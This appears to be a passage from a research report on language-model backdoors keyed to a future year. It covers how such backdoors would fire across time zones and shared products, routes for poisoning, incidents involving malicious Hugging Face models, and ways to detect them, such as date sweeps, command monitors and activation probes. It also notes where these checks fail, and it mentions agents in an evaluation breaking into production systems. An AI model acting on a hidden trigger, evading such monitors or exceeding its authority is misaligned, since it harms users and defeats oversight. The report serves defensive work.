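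That estimate treats every firing as a separate chance of discovery. But an operator who logged commands and searched for repeats would find the same upload about 3,000 times a day, which should make it easier to recognise. If nobody kept or read the logs, millions of firings might go unnoticed.

A single product with 1,000 requests a day would produce only three early firings. Wide adoption would make the attack on New Year's Day more damaging, but it would also produce more early firings, and so more chances for the backdoor to be exposed.

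Automatic monitoring would help, but it would produce many false alarms. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend caught every hidden upload in their evaluation and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. With one legitimate command per request, it would raise about 173,000 false alarms and 30,000 correct ones a day across the ten products. About one alarm in seven would be real, so an engineer who read 20 carefully would expect to find about three real ones. However, the evaluation contained only one malicious command, and the monitor might miss others.

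Sampling at a higher temperature would also expose the backdoor faster. At a temperature of 1.2, the same 4B model's false-firing rate was about 1.28%, which would mean 128,000 early firings a day.

Even the one backdoored model with no false firings in 1,000 test conversations might misfire in use. If the true rate of false firings is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *n* = 1,000, that chance is about 5% for a rate of 0.3% and 37% for a rate of 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still cause 10,000 early firings a day in the example.

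A publisher would need to run about 30 million test conversations with no early firing to be 95% confident that the backdoor would fire early less than once a day across ten million daily requests.

### Twenty-six hours of midnights

The new year begins first in Kiribati's Line Islands, which are 14 hours ahead of UTC. It begins 26 hours later in the last time zone, which is 12 hours behind UTC and contains only two uninhabited islands.

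| Clock that the software reads | Start of 2027, in UTC |
|---|---|
| Line Islands | 10:00, 31 December |
| New Zealand | 11:00, 31 December |
| Tokyo | 15:00, 31 December |
| Server set to UTC | 00:00, 1 January |
| New York | 05:00, 1 January |
| Los Angeles | 08:00, 1 January |
| Last time zone | 12:00, 1 January |

A backdoored product would switch on one time zone at a time if it read the date from each user's machine, but for all users at once if it read the date from a server set to UTC. That would happen at 9 a.m. on New Year's Day in Tokyo and 7 p.m. on New Year's Eve in New York. Servers usually synchronise their clocks over the network to well within a second, so separate companies using UTC would start putting the new year in their prompts at almost the same moment.

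The backdoor can't fire until a request arrives, but a product that handles a million requests a day gets about 12 a second. Even if traffic fell to a tenth of that on New Year's night, the product's first triggered request would probably arrive within a few seconds.

Traffic would affect the size of the first day's total more than its timing. 1 January 2027 is a Friday and a public holiday in many countries, so a coding agent used mainly at work might see only a small share of its normal requests until Monday 4 January. Scheduled jobs would still run, but fewer people would be at work to notice odd commands.

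If a product that uses local time misbehaved at midnight in New Zealand, operators of UTC-based products would have 13 hours before the date changed in theirs. To use that time as a warning, somebody would have to notice the behaviour, connect it to the date, work out which other products ran the same weights, and reach their operators on New Year's Eve.

Other triggers would not make every product switch on the same day. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave once their input reached a certain length. An ordinary conversation can grow past that length without anyone supplying a special phrase, but conversations reach it at different times. Ten products using such a model would have the backdoor from the day they adopted it, and a long conversation could reveal it at any point.

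### Ten failures with one cause

Companies often plan as though failures were independent. Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN institute, argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that this assumption fails when exposure is correlated.

Suppose each of ten products has a 1% chance of failing badly on a particular day. The expected number of failures is 0.1 regardless of how the risks are related, but the chance that many products fail together depends almost entirely on whether the failures share a cause.

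| Arrangement | At least one fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Two unrelated models, five products on each | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| One model behind all ten | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last two rows, the 1% is the chance that a model's shared fault makes every product using it fail. Sharing a model makes a day with no failures more likely, so it could look safer for years, but it also makes a day when many products fail at once vastly more likely.

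A company that keeps a backup assistant gets little protection from a backdoor triggered by the year if both assistants run the same weights and include the current date in their prompts. The number of separate model lineages matters more than the number of brands when estimating the risk of simultaneous failure.

### How many products could share one backdoor

Companies often adapt one downloaded model for many purposes, and a backdoor in the original might survive in all the adapted versions. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an experiment in which a backdoor in image models survived adaptation. Before adaptation, the trigger worked on 0.10% of test images, no more often than in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked on close to 99% in standard tests.

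BadBone is evidence only by analogy that adapted language models inherit backdoors. Its victims adapted the model by *prompt learning*, a lightweight form of customisation, and the attacker designed the backdoor to stay dormant until that step. Heavier retraining might weaken or remove a year trigger.

A planted trigger can exist throughout a family of language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies Gaperon, a suite of English-French models whose training deliberately included harmless backdoors. Certain words make a Gaperon model continue an English prompt in another language up to 99% of the time. These triggers are words, not dates, and the researchers know about them, so Gaperon doesn't show whether such a backdoor could stay secret.

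Someone other than the original developer can also alter a model and upload the altered copy. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison* reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear got an open model to write code with a serious vulnerability by training it on ten poisoned examples. This took about an hour and cost under $100. SilentCall's hidden command, a different behaviour, needed at least 750 examples.

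Making an altered copy of a model is easier than getting many products to adopt it. In May 2026, a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though somebody may have inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) traces the attack to a script in the repository that fetched password-stealing software. The case shows that a counterfeit can become popular quickly, or at least appear to, but it doesn't show how many commercial products used it, and the attack didn't work through the model's weights.

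**Poisoned public data.** An attacker who posted harmful documents on the public web might affect several developers who collected the same pages. Of the three routes, this one could most easily put a backdoor into models from unrelated companies.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the absolute number of documents mattered more. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave each model 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a particular string of text.

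The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, as in one earlier experiment, would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

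The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, or how unpredictable a text is. They judged text to be noticeably degraded when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained existing models further. In Llama 3.1 8B, whether a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

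An attacker may be able to get 250 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used open training set. That is well over a thousand times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment.

However, producing gibberish is much simpler than issuing a hidden command at the right moment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the instruction and safety training that commercial models receive, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In another experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

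They also did not use a date as the trigger, which could matter. An unusual string appears only in the poisoned documents, so the model never sees normal text following it. A year appears on countless ordinary web pages, where normal text does follow it. More clean data could therefore weaken a year trigger even though it hardly affected the string. A full date line in the style of a chat template would be rarer on the web and might not be weakened in this way. Both points are inferences, and no published experiment has planted a date trigger through web data and followed it through full commercial training.

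The evidence is strongest for a backdoor that someone deliberately adds while training a base model or a modified copy. Its reach would depend on how many products used those weights. Poisoned web data could reach more companies, but the attacker would have much less control over whether the trigger survives.

### From a firing to actual damage

A firing is only an attempt. Matsuoka separates the steps by which a hidden rule could cause damage across many systems, a scenario he names Order 66 after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its leaders. In his notation, the route that starts with a compromised release is

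*Q* = *I* ∧ *D* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *W* ∧ *U* ∧ *R*ᵢ ∧ *R*ₜ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so every condition has to hold:

| Symbol | Condition | In the case of a year-keyed backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | A harmful rule is present | The model's weights contain the backdoor |
| *D* | Dormancy: the rule survives until needed | It remains hidden and intact until New Year |
| *T* | Activation: something sets it off | The prompt states the trigger year |
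| *A* | Authority: the agent can act | The framework runs the hidden command |
| *W* | A target lies within that authority | The agent can read credentials or change files |
| *U* | Containment and recovery fail | Nobody stops the behaviour or repairs the damage in time |
| *R*ᵢ | The rule reaches enough systems | Many products use the weights |
| *R*ₜ | The trigger reaches enough systems | Many products state the live date |

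Someone who planted a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would have to deliver the phrase to each target, perhaps by email or on a web page. If the trigger is a year, date injection meets both *T* and *R*ₜ.

The formula for firings counts how often the backdoor activates but doesn't account for what the model is allowed to do in each product. A model in a chat product without tools could fire on every request but couldn't delete a file. An agent in a sealed workspace might damage that workspace but couldn't send anything out. If 30% of the triggered requests in the worked example came from agents that could use the network without approval, about 2.4 million of the 7.97 million firings could transmit data.

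That 30% is an assumption, and multiplying success rates from unrelated experiments would not give a sound replacement. Matsuoka treats his expression as a checklist and warns that a rate measured in one system may not hold when the steps occur together. The checklist is useful for defence because blocking any one condition stops an attack by this route. An operator who couldn't tell whether the weights were backdoored could still stop the upload by denying the agent access to outside servers.

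Matsuoka also describes attacks that need no compromised release. An attacker could write a harmful rule into an agent's stored memory after release, or one infected agent could pass instructions to others, as a computer worm does. In his hypothetical worm, infections eventually settle into growing by a factor of 1.092 per generation. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes nearly 80 generations, and defenders may be able to intervene before then. A year trigger needs no spreading phase because the backdoored weights are already deployed.

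### What has happened outside the laboratory

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the full chain, and no public forensic confirmation that a released model's weights contain a learned hidden behaviour. He limits both findings to the sources he reviewed. A backdoor that worked as intended would leave little public evidence before it was triggered, so the absence of a known case is less reassuring than it would be for a visible attack.

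Several incidents had some of the parts:

| Incident | What happened | How it differed from a year-keyed backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | An attacker put a destructive instruction into an official release, but a syntax error prevented it from running | The instruction was in the extension, not in model weights |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Malware tried to make coding agents already on the victims' machines search for sensitive files | The agents' models were clean |
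| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | A worm compromised 796 software packages and carried code to erase users' files under certain conditions | Ordinary code spread and ran without a model |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Malware in about 323 packages added commands that ran when a coding agent started | The persistent part was in configuration files |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems | The agents were pursuing their assigned task, with no hidden trigger |

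These incidents show that attackers can use trusted software channels and that agents sometimes have enough authority to do real damage. Even taken together, they are not an example of the whole chain occurring. Matsuoka states an explicit rule that separate observations of each step show only that the steps are possible.

Research continued after his review. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors in coding agents that reason before acting, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent with a self-activating data leak built into its weights. In both, researchers experimented on models they had altered themselves.

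The closest later incident became public in November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had a Windows program hidden after the weights in the model file, in a part that the software that loads the model doesn't read.

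The harmful instructions were in the chat template, which often also supplies the date. iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that the altered template contained an instruction for the model to begin each answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program. The computer was infected only if the user ran the command. The other three repositories targeted agents with terminal access. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* reports that their templates inserted false system commands when the user's message contained certain words.

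Two of the models also had a waiting period, because the attacker published them first and activated the trap later by changing the template. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* and 黃 agree on this sequence but differ on the details. HeadTopics states that the files contained the malware from the first upload, on 14 and 16 November, but had no means of running it until a template update on 26 November. 黃 describes the first files as completely clean, and Faisal gives later upload dates.

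Pillar Security (2025) had warned of poisoned templates more than a year earlier. Inspectors can read a template, unlike a rule in the weights, and Malspark released a tool that checks for suspicious instructions without running the model. A year-keyed backdoor would switch on without an update, but this attack depended on users having the altered template, so someone who kept an older copy would not have received the new instructions on 26 November.

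## What tests run before the trigger date can find

A company that evaluates a new model in November 2026 normally sends it prompts that state a date in that month or no date at all. If the model has a backdoor keyed to 2027, none of those prompts contains the trigger, however many the company sends.

### The date in evaluation software

Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used *evaluation stacks*, the programs that send benchmark questions to a model and score its answers, as they stood on 28 August 2026. None fixes the date by default. Five, including Stanford's HELM and Hugging Face's lighteval, normally apply the model's chat template, so a template that reads the clock can add the date of the run to the prompt. Four apply the template only if the user asks, and the other two leave the formatting to whichever server hosts the model.

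None of the eleven records the date as part of its results. Four keep the formatted prompt, but only in optional logs, restricted files or a cache. Someone reading an old benchmark score therefore usually can't tell which date the model received.

A buyer can't find out from published papers whether anyone has run a popular model with a 2027 date. Zahran and colleagues screened 69 papers from major conferences and kept the 16 that ran a model whose template inserts the current date. None states the date used in its prompts, although 13 name the type of graphics processor and 10 describe how the model chose its tokens. Three came with code that could set a fixed date in 2025, but the papers don't mention this.

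A company that repeats its tests every night with the live date will send its first 2027 prompt just after midnight on 1 January, at the same time as its customers. Even then, the test score might not fall, because a backdoored agent can do the requested work and also add a hidden command.

### Pinning one date leaves the others untested

Zahran and colleagues recommend pinning the date, logging it and reporting it with the other settings. This makes runs exactly repeatable, which researchers want when they compare two models.

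Pinning the date in a test can make a year-keyed backdoor harder to find. A test pinned to 14 July 2026 will still send that date in 2027, so it won't include a 2027 trigger, whereas an unpinned test run that year would. Zahran and colleagues caution that a pinned score depends on the date the tester chose. They suggest that developers check new models under several plausible dates and under unusual dates found by a search. This is more useful against backdoors than pinning a single date, though the plausible dates in their own study stopped at the end of 2026.

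A test is repeatable as long as each run uses a known date. A tester can set one date, run the prompts, then set another date and run them again.

### Sweeping future years

In a *date sweep*, a tester runs the same prompts repeatedly and changes only the stated date, each time to a date in a future year. This is easy with an open-weight model. The Llama templates accept a date from the caller, and if a template has no such setting, the tester can replace the system prompt or edit the template. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex read the machine's clock, so the tester would run them on an isolated machine and set its clock forward. If the agent runs `date`, it will then get the new date too.

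Testing each year from 2027 to 2036 with 1,000 prompts takes 10,000 requests, plus 1,000 with today's date for comparison. At ten requests a second, all 11,000 take about 18 minutes.

Detecting a reliable backdoor takes fewer than a thousand prompts per year, because the chance that it never fires in *n* suitable prompts is again (1 − *s*)ⁿ, where *s* is the firing rate.

| Firing rate | Suitable prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one firing |
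|---|---|
| 99.6% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The agents built by Pallakonda and colleagues belong in the top row. Using far more prompts makes sense because the tester doesn't know which ones are suitable.

A trigger could also be a single day. The same ten years contain 3,653 days, so testing each day with 1,000 prompts would take about 3.65 million requests, or just over four days on the same server. Spreading each year's 1,000 prompts over its days would keep the sweep at 10,000 requests, with two or three prompts for each day. Two or three odd answers in 10,000 are easy to overlook, so the tester would have to follow up each unrequested command with many more prompts for that date.

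Testing several date formats also multiplies the number of requests. The six templates that Zahran and colleagues examined use four formats between them, and running the yearly sweep in all four would take 40,000 requests. With an open-weight model, the format in its own template is the one to try first.

Ordinary models also change some of their answers with the date, so the tester should look for something that appears under only one year, such as an unrequested command or the same unfamiliar network address in many conversations. A sweep of the next few years would probably produce fewer false alarms than one that ran to 3000. Zahran and colleagues tested safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Llama 3.2 3B refused 6% of them at the baseline date but 18–22% under some dates far from the present, and Mistral Small's refusals rose from 12% to as much as 24%. No date from 2024 to 2026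 had a significant effect.

Judging by the firing rates Pallakonda and colleagues report, a tester who put 2026 in such an agent's prompt a year early, with a routine terminal task, would have received the hidden command almost every time. The researchers did not try a date sweep as a detection method, but they call for tests that vary the context, the tools and the temperature, and that probe harder wherever the model's behaviour begins to shift.

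### How a sweep could miss the backdoor

A sweep finds nothing if its prompts don't include the kind of task in which the behaviour appears. Anthropic reports that its sleeper agents for code answered non-coding questions normally whichever year the prompt gave, so a sweep made up of general-knowledge questions would have missed the backdoor.

Prompts from the product's logs reduce this problem because they cover the work that customers request. They help less if the backdoor has a second condition besides the date. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to slant its answers only when a prompt both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a position on policy. Suppose a backdoor required the year 2027 and some other feature found in one request in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 logged prompts would have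 about a 63% chance of including at least one with that feature.

Customers of a hosted model can't change a date that the provider adds on its own servers. They can write a future date into their instructions, but the model may then receive both dates, and no one has measured how often a backdoor keyed to the year fires on such a prompt. The provider can change its own date and test the model across a range of dates without this conflict. Customers would have to trust the provider's results or those of an outside evaluator with the same access.

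A model might also behave differently if other cues contradict the stated date. An agent whose prompt gives the year as 2027 may find files last changed in 2026, or search results with no news from 2027. Ordinary models react to some contradictions. When the stated date was 1 July 1963, one answer from Llama 3.2 3B included an objection that this was before the birth of the computer, and the commas in that objection broke the user's instruction to write without commas.

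Zahran and colleagues tested whether the knowledge cutoff printed just above the date caused Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy losses. Moving the stated cutoff to before the damaging dates of 1941 and 1963 recovered most of the lost accuracy. But a cutoff in the year 3000, which still contradicted those dates, also recovered 40–61% of it, so contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

Those were ordinary models given absurd dates, and there is only a hint of how backdoored models would respond. Pallakonda and colleagues kept source conversations dated before 2026 and wrote 2026 into the system message. Any dates in the terminal output would have contradicted the trigger, yet the backdoor still fired. But they don't report how many conversations contained such dates, and the training examples had the same mismatch. An attacker might train a backdoor to activate only when several cues agree. Testers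 could remove some of the contradictions by changing the test machine's clock and file dates, but imitating next year's news is much harder.

### Four methods tried on backdoored agents

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to detect their own backdoored agents, and compared the agents with clean models trained only on the normal copies of the conversations.

*Alignment benchmarks* failed to detect the backdoor. The researchers used four tests of truthfulness, social bias and over-refusal. On TruthfulQA, the clean and backdoored 8B models scored within 0.3 points of each other, and on XSTest the backdoored ones did better. The only large gap was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the 8B model trained on both copies scored about eight points below the clean one. The same gap for the 4B models was under two points, and with only one clean model of each size, the researchers couldn't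 rule out chance. Repeating these benchmarks with 2026 in the prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because their questions don't call for terminal commands.

*Sampling at high temperature* worked, and it doesn't require the tester to guess the year. At temperature *T*, each token's probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). If a model has only two options, with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, a temperature of 2 raises the unlikely one to about 3.1%. Sampling this way can therefore reveal a hidden command that the model almost never issues when the prompt gives a year before the trigger.

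The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts without the trigger year, using ten random seeds for each backdoored model. At a temperature of 2, between 2.1% and 4.1% of the conversations contained the hidden upload. The clean models produced none in 12,000 trials at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. Flagging any model that issued the command in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at a temperature of 2 separated all six backdoored models from the clean ones.

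That result depends on knowing what to look for. The researchers searched for text they had put into the command themselves, but a real tester would have to recognise an unknown command among output that high temperature has made less sensible. They suggest using their command classifier for this but did not test it on other commands. It wrongly flags 16.35% of ordinary commands, or about 490 in 3,000 conversations with one legitimate command each. The hidden upload would appear only 62 to 124 times. Sorting the flagged commands by destination might still expose it, because the same upload would keep recurring.

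*Comparing the weights* also separated the models, but it requires a clean model trained in the same way. For each block of weights, the researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions in the original and retrained models. This measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Model size | Largest value, clean model | Largest value, backdoored model | Ratio |
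|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The clean 8B model moved about four times as far from its original as the *backdoored* 4B model did. No fixed threshold would have worked for both sizes, so the test needs a matched clean model. The researchers trained theirs on the publisher's own data with the poisoned half removed, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. A publisher could also misstate its training method, and the researchers did not test how closely the clean model's training must match for the comparison to work. Comparing the models' internal activity on 500 prompts was less informative, with ratios of 1.04 for the 4B model and 1.20 for the 8B model.

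*Checking each command before it runs* gave the best results. A small classifier first labels every command as safe, worth a warning or critical. Critical commands then go to a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request warrants them. The test set had 6,826 legitimate commands and 3,181 copies of the hidden upload. The classifier marked every upload as critical. The second stage also caught every upload, and it cut the false alarm rate from 16.35% to 1.73%.

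The uploads were all the same command, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks. The classifier rated at least one legitimate command as slightly more dangerous than any of the uploads. Replacing the judge with a smaller model made detection worse than having no judge. The smaller model let through two uploads because the users happened to be asking about cloud storage credentials, which made the hidden command look relevant.

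The recommended version adds an average of 520 milliseconds per command on the test set, where nearly a third of the commands were malicious. In ordinary traffic, only the classifier's false alarms would go to the judge, so the average would be about 200 milliseconds.

Before the trigger year, the monitor has little to detect unless the tester triggers the backdoor. One untested way to do that is to run a date sweep on an isolated machine with the monitor on, which would also spare the tester from reading thousands of conversations.

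### Looking inside the model

A command monitor doesn't catch subtle flaws in generated code. Researchers have searched models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt, for signs of backdoors that insert such flaws.

In 2024, Anthropic tested a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, on its year-triggered sleeper agents. To build one probe, the researchers gave the model a question, "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations *h* at the last token each time. The score of a new prompt *x* was then

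score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · (*h*(no) − *h*(yes))

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The probe used neither the trigger nor an example of bad code. Even so, a prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one in 99.3% of random pairs, a measure known as AUROC.

The probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but did not separate non-coding questions by year, so it was detecting more than the digits. It found no difference in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal this strong. According to a reply in the comments on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous did not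 get it to reveal the backdoor.

A probe still needs the trigger in the prompt. Coding questions dated 2023 looked harmless to the probe because the model was going to answer them harmlessly. Before the trigger year, a tester would have to run the probe on prompts with a range of future dates. The tester would not have to generate the code and check it for flaws, which takes the most work when each flaw is different.

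Changing the date can also change a probe's error rates. Zahran and colleagues calibrated probes for harmful requests in Llama 3.2 3B to flag 1% of benign prompts at one date, then tested them with 25 other dates. With a date in 1963, the probes flagged 10–12% of benign prompts. With some dates in December 2024 and in January, they missed 3.7–4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4%. These probes were not designed to detect backdoors, but the result suggests that when a sweep of dates produces more alarms in one year, testers should check whether a clean model shows the same rise.

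*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* also used a year trigger, again 2024 versus 2023, in a model with only 360 million parameters. The study subtracted the original model's activations from those of the backdoored one and used a *sparse autoencoder* to break the difference into thousands of features. When the best feature was active, the prompt always contained the trigger, but the feature was active on only 25% of prompts with the trigger.

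The scoring method partly determined both numbers. It counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts had the trigger, no feature could be counted as active on more than 25% of them, and the best feature reached that limit. But the study chose that feature using labels that identified the triggered prompts, which a tester wouldn't have in advance. Every prompt dated 2024 also had the trigger, so the feature might have responded to the year rather than the backdoor. Testing a model retrained on harmless code from both years would have shown whether it did.

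A feature that reliably detects a trigger may not cause the hidden behaviour. In models with word triggers, *LLM Forensics* found that some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output. Switching off certain other features suppressed the hidden behaviour.

Two recent methods try to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, which is closer to a tester's position before the trigger year. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. For one suspect model, a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed tag, prompts with the tag scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts with near misses of the tag scored 6.1 above. None of the backdoors they describe had a year as its trigger. A year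 trigger would be harder to test for, because the clean model would not have been trained on prompts dated 2027 and might differ from the suspect model on them for that reason alone.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner instead tries to make a model reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data, then searches them for recurring text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but it may miss triggers that depend on context. It also works only if the model has memorised the data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored. The scanner might work fairly well on a backdoor triggered by the year, because about half of the backdoor's training conversations would state the same future year.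 If a model tested in 2026 kept producing fragments dated 2027, the tester would know which year to try first in a sweep of dates.
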